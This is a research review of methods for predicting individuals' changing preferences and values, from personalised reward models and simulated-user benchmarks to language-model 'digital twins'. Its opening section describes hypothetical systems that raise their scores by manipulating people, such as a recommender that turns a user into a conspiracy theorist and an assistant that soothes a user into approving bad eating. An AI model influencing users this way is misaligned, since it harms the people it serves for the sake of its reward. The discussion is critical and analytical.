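
*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Even a perfect prediction of the second request would not show whether the assistant should grant it.

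The earlier view deserves some weight because people make commitments to bind themselves later. But a system that always follows it can lock people into views they would have outgrown. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a client who approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. It then keeps encouraging these patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

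Using the later view respects what the person wants now and may draw on more experience. But a system scored on how well it satisfies later preferences can raise its score by changing them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. Over a long enough period, a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at each moment will convert him. They compare eight ways of choosing or combining a person's changing preferences, and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

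A third candidate is the view a person would hold on reflection. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems should ensure that changes in people's values are endorsed on reflection, coherent, well informed and protected from manipulation. The conditions beyond endorsement are necessary because an assistant's influence could produce a person's approval. For example, Alice's assistant might soothe her worries about health until she sincerely approves of eating badly.

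A reflective view may also be hard to measure without altering it. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often construct preferences while answering. In one well-known experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when its description gave the survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. The wording of an invitation to reflect could also shape the answer.

When people make kidney choices over two weeks with no AI trying to influence them, the best standard seems to be the answer they endorse on reflection, because it would discard lapses and keep changes they can defend. But none of the three experiments showed participants their conflicting answers and asked which one they stood by.

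Choices alone can't show why a person's weights changed. Suppose a person gives weights of 0.2 to each life-year and 0.5 to each child in the first session, but by the fifth session counts only life-years. The person may have concluded that having children shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, or may be tired and have stopped reading the line about children. The choices would be the same either way, so collecting more of the same kind won't settle which explanation is right. Yet a model should adopt the new weights if the person changed their mind and ignore them if the person was tired. Keswani and colleagues face this problem with the participants who came to rely on fewer features.

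Response times don't show whether people were using a considered rule or a tired shortcut, because either can make answers faster. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart on average, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off between them, but boredom with the task might not have.

Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. Stated reasons also need checking, because they may not match how people choose. In the extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?*, the people with the most stable answers relied on few features but rated a larger number as important. Their descriptions therefore matched their fitted models less well than did the descriptions given by people with less stable answers.

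## Tests on people's ratings of language-model answers

Unlike kidney patients in an experiment, who differ in a few features that the researcher picked, two chatbot answers can differ in almost anything, from length and tone to how readily they take sides. A reward model therefore has to learn the relevant features itself. People also ask their own questions, so two raters seldom judge the same pair of answers, and there is often no majority answer to use as a baseline. The population baseline is instead a single Bradley-Terry reward model, the *general model*, trained on everyone's choices. The training data don't record who made each choice, so the model makes the same prediction for everybody.

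People's ratings of language-model answers reflect their taste in writing as well as their values, so they are weaker evidence about moral prediction than responses to dilemmas. But the ratings cover many more subjects, and a model that learns its own features from them could in principle handle cases nobody anticipated.

### Many people or many answers each

PRISM contains crowdworkers' conversations with language models and the scores they gave to competing replies. Cai and colleagues dropped people with fewer than six conversations, which left 1,287 users with about six each. Lee and colleagues used 1,246 users and paired the highest-scored reply in each exchange with the lowest-scored one, which makes the choices easier than typical ones. They had about nine pairs per person for fitting and nine for testing.

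With nine test choices per person, each person's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. PRISM can therefore be used to test whether a method helps on average across many people, but not how well it predicts any one of them.

The Reddit summary data, by contrast, cover few people but include many comparisons from each. Annotators compared two summaries of the same Reddit post, and 40 of them made enough comparisons for Cai and colleagues to use, about 3,750 each. Half of those are enough to measure how accurately a model predicts one person's choices to within about a percentage point. But 40 people are a small sample, and personal values can affect judgements of summaries less than judgements of open conversations. To imitate scarce feedback, researchers fit their models to only 100 or 150 comparisons from each training user and 50 from each new user.

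Xu and colleagues add a third set of real raters, from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbot replies. They kept 38 active users, each with at least 25 comparisons for training.

All three groups of researchers split their users in half. Answers from *seen users* help train the shared scoring functions. The researchers use answers from *unseen users* only to fit the model to each of those users. For both halves, they hold out the test choices.

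### Small gains over the general model

The table gives the percentage of choices that three methods predicted correctly: Cai and colleagues' meta-learning method, Lee and colleagues' variational factorisation, and Xu and colleagues' semi-supervised method, PerSPL. The Reddit rows use 150 comparisons from each seen user.

| Data and method | Seen users, general model | Seen users, personalised | Unseen users, general model | Unseen users, personalised |
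|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, meta-learning | 64.3 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| PRISM, variational factorisation | 60.0 | 62.1 | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| Reddit, meta-learning | 68.1 | 69.0 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| Reddit, variational factorisation | 61.5 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| Reddit, PerSPL | 64.4 | 70.9 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, PerSPL | 80.3 | 83.0 | 78.1 | 81.0 |

Personalisation helps in every row, but usually by no more than two or three points. Cai and colleagues also report slightly higher results for meta-learning, 65.2% on PRISM and 69.8% on Reddit for unseen users. Those runs start from a newer pretrained model than most of the competing methods used, so the table gives the results from the older model.

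In their results, most of the improvement over a ready-made reward model came from learning what raters like as a group, rather than from personalisation. The ready-made model, with no training on PRISM, predicted 59.5% of unseen users' choices. Training the general model on PRISM users' pooled choices raised this to 64.2%, a gain of 4.7 points, and the personalised method reached 64.9%, a further gain of 0.7 points. On Reddit the corresponding gains were 5.6 and 1.3 points.

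Most earlier personalised methods did no better than the general model on PRISM. For unseen users, the factorised model of Bose and colleagues scored 63.1% and the variational method of Poddar and colleagues scored 64.0%. SynthesizeMe infers a written persona from a user's past choices and adds it to the prompt of a language model that acts as judge. The prompted judge scored 63.4%, slightly below the general model, and a fine-tuned version scored 64.5%.

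Accuracy was about the same for seen and unseen users. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that existing methods learn little from any individual's answers. That seems a better explanation than good generalisation to new people, because the general model, which treats everyone alike, shows no gap either.

PerSPL's gain of five to six points on Reddit is the exception, but much of it comes from a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues' general model scored 65.2% for unseen users, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs. That is only slightly above the 64.6% scored by a ready-made reward model with no training on these annotators. Cai and colleagues' general model reached 68.2% in a nearly identical set-up, and PerSPL's gain over that score is about two points.

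Details of training can matter as much as personalisation. With its two additions switched off, PerSPL has the same scoring architecture as the model of Bose and colleagues and uses the same pretrained features. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, this reduced version predicted 69.0% of seen users' Reddit choices, compared with 65.2% for their run of the Bose model. Since two versions of nearly the same model can differ by almost four points, a difference of one or two points between a personalised model and a general one is hard to interpret.

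The Chatbot Arena data had only 571 test comparisons across all 38 users, and the gain of 2.9 points for unseen users amounts to about eight choices. Xu and colleagues give confidence intervals for their comparisons with the strongest competitor, but they calculated them by resampling five training runs, so the intervals don't show how much the result would change with a different 38 people.

### Is the gain personal?

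A personalised method can beat the general model by better predicting what people like in general, without learning anything about individuals. Two results suggest that this explains part of the gains.

Cai and colleagues varied the number of shared scoring functions in their method. With one function, a person's weight can only stretch or shrink all the scores, so the same reply scores highest for everyone unless the weight is negative. Adding a second function improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference, so the personal weights probably contributed little.

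Lee and colleagues' method relies on a training objective that moves predictions towards 0.5 when the scoring functions disagree. When they replaced it with the ordinary objective, accuracy for unseen PRISM users fell from 61.6% to 58.1%, below the general model's 60.2%. The general model's training included nothing comparable.

A more direct check would be to predict each person's choices with somebody else's weights and see how far accuracy falls. He and colleagues made a similar comparison with their annotators' past judgements, and predictions based on the person's own judgements scored only about three to four points higher than those based on a stranger's.

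Lee and colleagues also tested whether the predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes. For example, about 70% of choices given a probability of 0.7 should turn out as predicted. Such accuracy matters for a system that has to decide whether to act or ask first. On PRISM, the average discrepancy was 8.4 percentage points for the general model and 2.7 for their model. On Reddit, the discrepancy fell from 13.5 to 7.6 points with 100 comparisons from each seen user, but rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2, with 150. Some of the improvement may not come from modelling individuals, since a general model's probabilities could also be made less extreme.

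Lee and colleagues tested their method with versions of the same underlying language model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and overall accuracy on PRISM rose only slightly, from 60.9% to 61.6%. The maximum possible accuracy depends on how often people would repeat their own choices, so it can't be calculated without asking them the same questions more than once.

### More answers from a new person

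Lee and colleagues fitted their model to one, three, five, seven or nine choices from each unseen PRISM user. It was more accurate than its competitors at each number of choices. The best competitor, PAL, represents each person as a mixture of a few typical preferences. The lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, with a single choice. It was 0.8 points when both models used all the available choices, which averaged nine or ten per person.

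Lee and colleagues conclude that their shared functions help most when data is scarce. That is plausible, but we can learn very little about a person from one choice between two long replies. Because the lead is already at its largest after one choice, it must come mostly from better predictions about people in general.

Cai and colleagues also found that accuracy for unseen users rose steadily with more examples for every method they plotted. Bose and colleagues' model improved noticeably only with the larger numbers of examples, as expected for a model that has to fit each person's weights from scratch.

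Cai and colleagues tested seen Reddit users with 100 and 150 comparisons per person. With the larger number, the personalised model improved from 68.7% to 69.0% and the general model from 67.8% to 68.1%. Because both gained 0.3 points, the extra comparisons evidently helped both models to judge summaries, but there is no sign that they revealed more about the individual annotators.

The most precise figures for new people come from simulated users. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per unseen user from 10 to 50, PerSPL's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 66.0%, while the meta-learning method's stayed at 64.7%. In the simulations of Barreto and colleagues, accuracy rose from 55% to 77% over the first 30 answers. Their simulated users had unusual tastes that a general model could hardly predict, so personal answers could add much more than in Xu and colleagues' test.

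### The people predicted worst

Average accuracy can hide people for whom the model fails completely. Cai and colleagues got 37.9% accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of unseen PRISM users, which looks like such a failure, and only 53.2% for the worst-predicted half. They attribute such results to unusual preferences that are hard to learn.

Luck alone could produce almost exactly these numbers. Suppose each prediction has a 65% chance of being right, whoever the user is, and each user has nine test choices, as in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM. By chance, five or six predictions would be right for some users, and three or eight for others. If users were ranked by accuracy, the lowest tenth would average 37% and the lower half 53%. The figures are therefore no evidence that some people are harder to predict than others, although some probably are.

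The Reddit data has enough test choices per person to answer the question for its own annotators. But there are only 20 unseen users, so the worst-predicted tenth is two people.

### Simulated users

Because real raters give so few answers, researchers often invent users. PersonalLLM, a popular benchmark, is built in four steps:

1. Collect eight replies to each of 9,402 prompts.
2. Have ten existing reward models score every reply.
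3. Create a simulated user by drawing ten random weights, one for each reward model.
4. Pair the reply with the highest weighted score with the reply that has the lowest, and record the first as the user's choice.

On the most diverse version of this benchmark, Lee and colleagues' method correctly predicted 95.1% of unseen users' choices, compared with 90.5% for the general model. The method reduced the general model's errors by nearly half on this version, but by less than 4% for the real people in PRISM.

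The simulated users are easier to predict for several reasons. Their preferences are a weighted sum of shared scoring functions, exactly as factorised models assume, so such a model can represent every simulated user. They never contradict themselves. They also choose only between their favourite and least favourite replies, which helps to explain why even the general model is right nine times out of ten.

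The simulated users are also less varied than their number suggests. In the most diverse version, each user's random weights fall almost entirely on one of the ten reward models, so Lee and colleagues' 2,000 users have only about ten distinct sets of preferences. A new user nearly always shares one of these with about a hundred of the 1,000 training users. Even so, in the same experiment, the factorised model of Shenfeld and colleagues scored 94.4% for seen users but only 81.1% for unseen ones, well below the general model's 90.5%.

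In the HelpSteer2 dataset, people rated replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to these ratings, creating each simulated user by drawing random weights for the five attributes. The ratings are real, but the simulated users' priorities may not match any real person's. For example, a user might care almost exclusively about verbosity. The small gains from using 50 answers instead of 10 come from this dataset.

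Another experiment on HelpSteer2 shows that comparisons between methods can be misleading. Xu and colleagues reversed a random share of the labels to imitate careless answers. PerSPL's lead over the meta-learning method was largest, at 6.7 points, when they reversed half of the labels. Reversing half of the labels at random removes all information about what a user prefers, so the lead can't come from learning users' preferences better.

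Studies of real people can also use simulation at the last step. Lee and colleagues tested whether their model would pick better replies for PRISM users. They generated eight replies per question, used each reward model to select one, and used GPT-5.1 to judge from the user's profile which selection suited that user. Their method won more often than its rivals. The users never saw the replies, so the result reflects GPT-5.1's prediction of what a person with that profile would like.

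### Personalized RewardBench

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate personal preference from general quality. They started with 2,830 questions from the LaMP-QA dataset, which people had asked about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, or society and culture. The dataset also contains each person's earlier questions and about five *rubric aspects* per question, which are points an answer should cover to satisfy that person. The aspects were derived from the needs the person had described. For a question about a difficulty at work, one aspect was communication with the supervisor.

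A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote two replies to each question, one to satisfy the aspects and one to avoid them. The benchmark counts the first as the user's choice. Five annotators scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers had unsatisfactory ones rewritten. In the final version, the preferred replies averaged about 4.9 for meeting the person's needs and the rejected ones about 1.5.

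The people who asked the questions never compared the replies, so their preferences are inferred from what they wrote about their needs. Their preferences should usually match those stated needs, but someone may ask for advice about a supervisor and then prefer a reply that questions whether to stay in the job.

No model that Ma and colleagues tested got above 76% in any of the three areas:

| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
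|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2-7B reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |

In this main test, the models received only the question and the replies, with no information about the person. The scores are therefore a population baseline for how often a model using general good sense picks the reply written for this user. Ma and colleagues present the result as a failure of personalisation, but the test can't show how well the models would use a person's history. Developers have since released newer versions of the three commercial models.

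Besides fitting the person less well, the rejected replies scored lower on general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 against 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones. Simple classifiers given only style features, such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of", picked the preferred reply 61% to 65% of the time. The pairs therefore contain clues unrelated to the person. This doesn't show that the reward models relied on style, because the classifiers had trained on other pairs from the same benchmark and the reward models had not.

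As an upper limit, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the true rubric aspects, which raised its accuracy to between 97.8% and 99.1%. They call this an oracle and treat the gap of more than 20 points as room for improvement. The oracle's task is easier than a personal model's, because it only has to recognise which reply follows the instructions it is given, while a personal model must first infer what the person wants. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote both replies. Its near-perfect accuracy shows that the labels are consistent with the rubrics, but a person's earlier questions may not contain enough information to reconstruct those rubrics.

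When Ma and colleagues pasted a person's earlier questions into the prompt, the reward models became less accurate. They then trained a separate *planner* model to guess the rubric aspects from the person's history and the new question. With these guesses, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did better than they had with no history. This suggests that such models can use a summary of what matters to someone more easily than the raw record.

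### New topics as well as new people

With these ratings, the closest test of transfer between kinds of dilemma would hold out topics as well as people. For example, a model might learn someone's preferences from their conversations about work and then predict their choices in conversations about religion. Such tests are rare. Cai and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all report accuracy on new users judging a familiar mixture of cases, but none of them uses a user's choices on some topics to predict that user's choices on others.

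Xu and colleagues instead varied which language models wrote the replies. PerSPL learns partly from replies that nobody has judged, and in one experiment some of these came from models that had written none of the judged replies. For simulated PersonalLLM users, the unjudged replies added 3.2 points when none came from these new models, but only 0.7 when all of them did. The users and their judged comparisons stayed the same, so the experiment tests how useful unjudged replies remain when their source changes. It doesn't test whether a person's preferences carry over to new subjects.

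Ma and colleagues come closer, because they trained five kinds of reward model on choices from Chatbot Arena and tested them on Personalized RewardBench, where both the people and the source of the questions were new. They ran each model with and without a written description of the user. Among versions built on a language model with 3 billion parameters, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model was the most accurate in all three areas, at 69% to 71%. Adding the description lowered its accuracy by one to three percentage points. PAL, which has to turn the description into a mixture of typical preferences, was close to guessing, with 51% accuracy in two areas and 56% in the third.

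With a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the descriptions helped in 12 of 15 comparisons. But no version of the larger model matched the smaller Bradley-Terry model in the same area, so the descriptions may have helped because the larger model predicted poorly without them.

Ma and colleagues also had to alter several methods that normally learn from a user's past choices, because the benchmark has one question per person and no choices. In this test, a model predicts people's preferences from what they have asked about. In a test of transfer across families, the model would instead have many of a person's choices, all from other families. Researchers could run a small test of that kind on PRISM by dividing each person's conversations by subject, but each person has only about six conversations, so the model would have few choices to learn from.

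## Language models that answer as a particular person

A language model can predict a person's answers without anyone fitting weights. Researchers put a record of the person into the prompt, such as an interview transcript, survey history or list of their values. They add a new question and tell the model to answer as that person would. Dickerson and colleagues tried a narrow version of this with 20 kidney decisions. The records used for digital twins are much longer, but often contain no answers to the kind of question the twin must answer.

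The main advantage of a language model is that it can attempt any question. A weighted sum fitted to kidney cases has no weight for the helmsman's promise, but a language model has learned from a great deal of text about promises. Suppose a woman mentions in an interview that she left a job because her employer broke his word. The model may use this remark to predict that she would rescue the swimmer with the promise. But it may also overlook the remark and rely on a stereotype, answering as it would for any churchgoing woman of 70. The answer alone wouldn't show which it had done.

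Peng and colleagues describe this in Bayesian terms. The language model's default answer is the prior, and the person's record moves the prediction away from it. This resembles shrinkage in a hierarchical model, with two differences. A hierarchical model sets the strength of the shrinkage by estimating from data how much people vary, whereas nobody sets it in a prompted language model. The language model's predictions also shrink towards its own default, which may differ from the population average.

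### Two-hour interviews

The best results so far come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and used GPT-4o, while the current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The transcripts average about 6,500 words.

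Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. They also played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers compared twins built from five kinds of record. They removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, and they never gave a twin the answer it had to predict. When a survey-based twin had to predict a personality trait, they withheld all of the person's answers about that trait.

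| What the model received | Survey accuracy | Personality error (1–5 scale) | Games error (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| No model: same prediction for everyone | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
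| No model: the person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone scored 59.3% on the survey, and demographic details added almost nothing to this baseline. Interview and survey answers together added 13.5 points, about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and participants' test-retest agreement. This gain from personal information is much larger than the gain from methods for predicting chatbot ratings.

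An earlier version of the work emphasised normalised accuracy, which is accuracy divided by test-retest agreement. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, cite its survey scores as 0.83 with the interview and 0.74 with demographic details alone. The scores were 0.80 for personality and 0.66 for the games. Apart from the flaw in dividing by test-retest agreement, normalised accuracy makes weak predictions look good. In the current data, predicting the most common answer would score 0.75.

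Some of the gain comes from facts about people's lives, which are easier to infer than their values. In an example from Park and colleagues, a participant mentions being a full-time student, so the model can infer that they have no workplace supervisor. Participants directly answered about one in ten survey questions during their interviews, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Interviews worked better than survey answers for predicting background, work, religion, class and well-being, but worse for predicting attitudes. A person's other opinions may therefore be more useful than their life story for predicting their value judgements.

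Decision trees trained on other participants' answers to the question being predicted reached 72.6% accuracy. The best twin was almost exactly as accurate without being given anyone's answer to that question, so a twin can be useful for a question that no one has answered yet. When such answers exist, training on them helps. Fine-tuning on other participants' records and answers raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, from 69.0% to 75.2%.

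The rich records also made the twins less stereotyped. Twins with only demographic details agreed with a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, on 75% of questions, and with the person on 61%. Twins with interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. Deleting a random 80% of each interview transcript lowered survey accuracy by only 2.3 points, so much shorter interviews would have been nearly as useful.

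Five of the researchers have a commercial interest in the result. Three co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, one holds equity in it, and one co-founded another simulation company. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before either company was founded, but made the revisions afterwards.

### From opinions to games

The games were a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and both roles in a trust game. In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another. The twins' records contained opinions, personality ratings and life stories, but none of the person's choices in such games, so the games test transfer across families more directly than the survey questions do.

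Giving the prompted twins richer records did not improve their predictions. Every twin had an average error of 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by only 0.21, so there were stable individual differences to predict. The twins' answers correlated less with the real choices when the record included survey answers (at most 0.50) than when it contained only demographic details (0.56).

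Park and colleagues attribute the failure to *hyper-rationality*, the twins' tendency to choose the option that earns the most. They suggest that interviews capture what people say they value but not how those values affect choices when money and reputation are at stake. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but the model achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A single answer for everyone can have a lower error than the average choice on this measure, because the median minimizes average absolute error and the mean may not. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that the fine-tuned model had learned about individuals.

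### Five hundred answers and 164 new outcomes

Twin-2K-500, which Toubia and colleagues released in 2025, is a public dataset for building language-model twins of real people. Over four waves, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions. These included 279 questions on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences and 48 from experiments on biases, plus demographic questions and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. In the first tests, twins built from these answers reached 72% accuracy on held-out questions but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the human participants.

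Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring algorithms. This was a harder test because many of the questions had little in common with those in the records. The full twins had an accuracy of 0.748, no better than twins with only demographic details, and the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only about 0.20.

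The twins gave less varied answers than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the answer of a model with no personal information, but 0.252 away from the real person's. This comparison slightly understates the twins' accuracy, because people are inconsistent in ways that even a perfect predictor would miss. Still, the twins were closest, at 0.132, to the versions given only demographic details, so most of the 500 answers had little effect.

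Correlations were higher for outcomes related to conflict, helping others and personality. They were lower for politics, and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. Moral questions often have a socially acceptable answer, so they may be among the harder ones to predict.

Peng and colleagues also found signs that the model had learned the results of famous experiments. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a classic study but not in a newly designed one. Tests on well-known moral dilemmas could be misleading for the same reason.

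The main results use GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Replacing it with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help, and the best correlation in any configuration was 0.232. The current results of Park and colleagues use a more recent model than any of these, so a better model could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

### Why accuracy can hide a weak correlation

Peng and colleagues' accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses, so a predictor can score well by staying near the middle of the scale. If real answers were spread evenly over a continuous scale, guessing at random would score 0.67 on average and always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75, even though neither method uses any information about the person.

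Suppose five people give ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. Predicting 3 for all of them is off by 1.2 points on average. Dividing that error by the length of the scale, 6, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an accuracy of 0.80, although the predictions don't distinguish between the five people. A second predictor gives 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. It ranks everyone correctly, with a correlation of 1, but its accuracy is 0.67 because every prediction is two points too high.

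A correlation of 0.2 also means that the twins can contain real information about individuals and still be almost no more accurate than predicting the average for everyone. Compared with that baseline, a predictor with correlation r multiplies the spread of the errors by √(1 − r²) at best, even after ideal rescaling. For r = 0.2, this factor is 0.98, a reduction of 2%.

The improvement is easier to see when correlations are stronger. On the question about lack of control, the 500 answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy from 0.892 to 0.907. The average error fell about 14%, from 0.108 to 0.093, though Peng and colleagues call accuracy virtually unchanged.

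They also point out that Park and colleagues' original version calculated correlations across questions within each person, which can be high even without any information about the individual. In the current version, twins given only demographic details have a correlation of 0.73 for personality, but their average error is the same as from predicting the sample mean.

Group averages are an even weaker test of individual prediction. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* points out that randomly reassigning the twins' answers among the participants would leave the averages and experimental effects unchanged but remove all information about individuals. In 12 behavioural studies reconstructed from Twin-2K-500, the twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about who differed from the average.

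### How much the record has to do with the question

Twins seem to do best when their record covers subjects similar to that of the new question. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same people repeatedly over decades about subjects such as work, family and household spending. They tested the twins of 500 participants on 183 held-out questions from the panel. The best accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 74.8% on a similar scale in Peng and colleagues' study, and the best correlation was 0.590, about three times theirs.

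The held-out questions came from the same survey as the record, and a person's answers about their job, income and household are closely connected. The higher correlation is therefore good evidence that the predictions extend to new questions of a familiar kind, but it provides little evidence about whether they transfer to moral dilemmas.

Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the panel's questions by entropy, a measure of how evenly people's answers are spread over the options, and gave the twins growing portions of the list. More information helped, but three quarters of the questions provided most of the benefit. With the full record, the original questions and answers worked better than a written summary of the person. Letting the model reason before it answered raised the correlation but not the accuracy.

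Social media posts proved a much weaker record in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The models did not consistently predict better with the posts than without them, and longer excerpts did not steadily reduce the error. Predictions were better for people with average traits. For people with extreme traits, they often stayed near the middle of the scale.

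Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models the person's actual trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 was then best at giving answers that matched the scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so at least part of its difficulty was in inferring the traits from the posts. The study used GPT-4 and versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, all well behind current models.

Even when a person's record is relevant, the useful parts may need to be picked out. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, studied the 40 purchase decisions in Twin-2K-500. Their program reads the purchase questions, proposes traits that might matter, looks for evidence of each trait in a person's other answers, and keeps the traits that improve predictions. It also learns a rule for when each trait should affect the decision. Using 20 people's decisions about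 20 products, the program selected two traits, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, and measured them with only seven survey questions.

The researchers then tested this short profile on 30 new people and 20 new products. The small language model predicted 62.3% of their decisions correctly when given the profile, compared with 57.3% when given the full survey history. The figures were 62.6% and 55.8% when the researchers scored the predictions against the same people's decisions in a later wave. Three other models given the full history, including the larger GPT-5.4, were not significantly more accurate than the small model with the short profile.

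Some of the improvement may come from learning how people in general respond to prices and brands, because the program learned from 400 real decisions and the full-history version had none. People's own decisions in the two waves agreed 85% of the time, so the short profile still missed a lot. Deng and colleagues claim only that the method works for new people and products within the purchase task, not for other kinds of question.

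### Predicting statements about values

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on values, whereas the records and questions considered so far cover much more. To build their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, Jiang and colleagues turned 253 questions from the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death", and recorded which statements each of about 93,000 people had chosen.

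A model receives 50 to 200 of a person's statements and predicts that person's choices on 39 other questions. The easier version of the test groups the options by general direction, for example secure or insecure. The harder version requires the exact answer, such as "very secure" or "quite secure". The table gives the accuracy for 800 people.

| Method | General direction | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
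| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographic details | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on other people | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Giving GPT-4o two hundred statements raised its accuracy on the easier version by nearly nine points, which suggests it learned something about the person. But it was still less accurate than a method that ignores the person and gives the most common answer. None of the ten language models that Jiang and colleagues prompted beat this population baseline, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within half a point.

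Personal statements helped more on some subjects than on others. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 37.2% to 72.8% on religious values and from 65.5% to 77.8% on ethical values and norms, but accuracy on economic values stayed at about 58%. A person's religious views are probably easy to infer from their other statements, while their views on competition or inequality may be less closely related to those statements.

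The statements evidently contained far more information than the prompted models used. A simple method that finds the people whose answers best match the person's and copies their majority choice beat the population baseline by almost nine points. A small Llama model did slightly better after Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it with answers from 1,600 people for each question. Both methods relied on other people's answers to the question being predicted, so neither could be used for a new kind of dilemma. The prompted models could be, but their results here give little reason to trust them. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the survey-based twins of Park and colleagues suggest that newer models can do better, though on a different survey and with Americans only.

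### Written value profiles

A written description of a person's values is shorter than hundreds of answers, and the person can read and correct it. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) generate such descriptions automatically in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a *value profile* that would explain them. A second model, the decoder, reads only the profile and predicts the person's other ratings. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

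They measured a profile's usefulness by how much it reduced the decoder's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the decoder assigned to the real rating. Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.90 with the person's past ratings, and 0.93 with a profile written from those ratings. The ratings then provide 0.10 of usable information, and the profile keeps 0.07, or 70% of it.

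On the four largest of six datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the information in people's past ratings. This percentage is relative to how much the ratings themselves improve predictions, so it can be high even when the predictions are inaccurate. Demographic details generally helped less than profiles, except on a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was very informative.

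Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. Eight shared profiles worked about as well as individual ones for political opinions and judgements of whether chatbot conversations were toxic, but much less well for moral judgements. The moral dataset covers about 4,000 values and supplies a true profile for each "rater", so it seems closer to a test of applying one stated value than of predicting the judgements of a person with competing values.

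In a new case, only some of a person's values will matter. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, measure 19 values with a standard questionnaire and select the relevant ones for each request:

selection score = importance of the value to the person × relevance to the request

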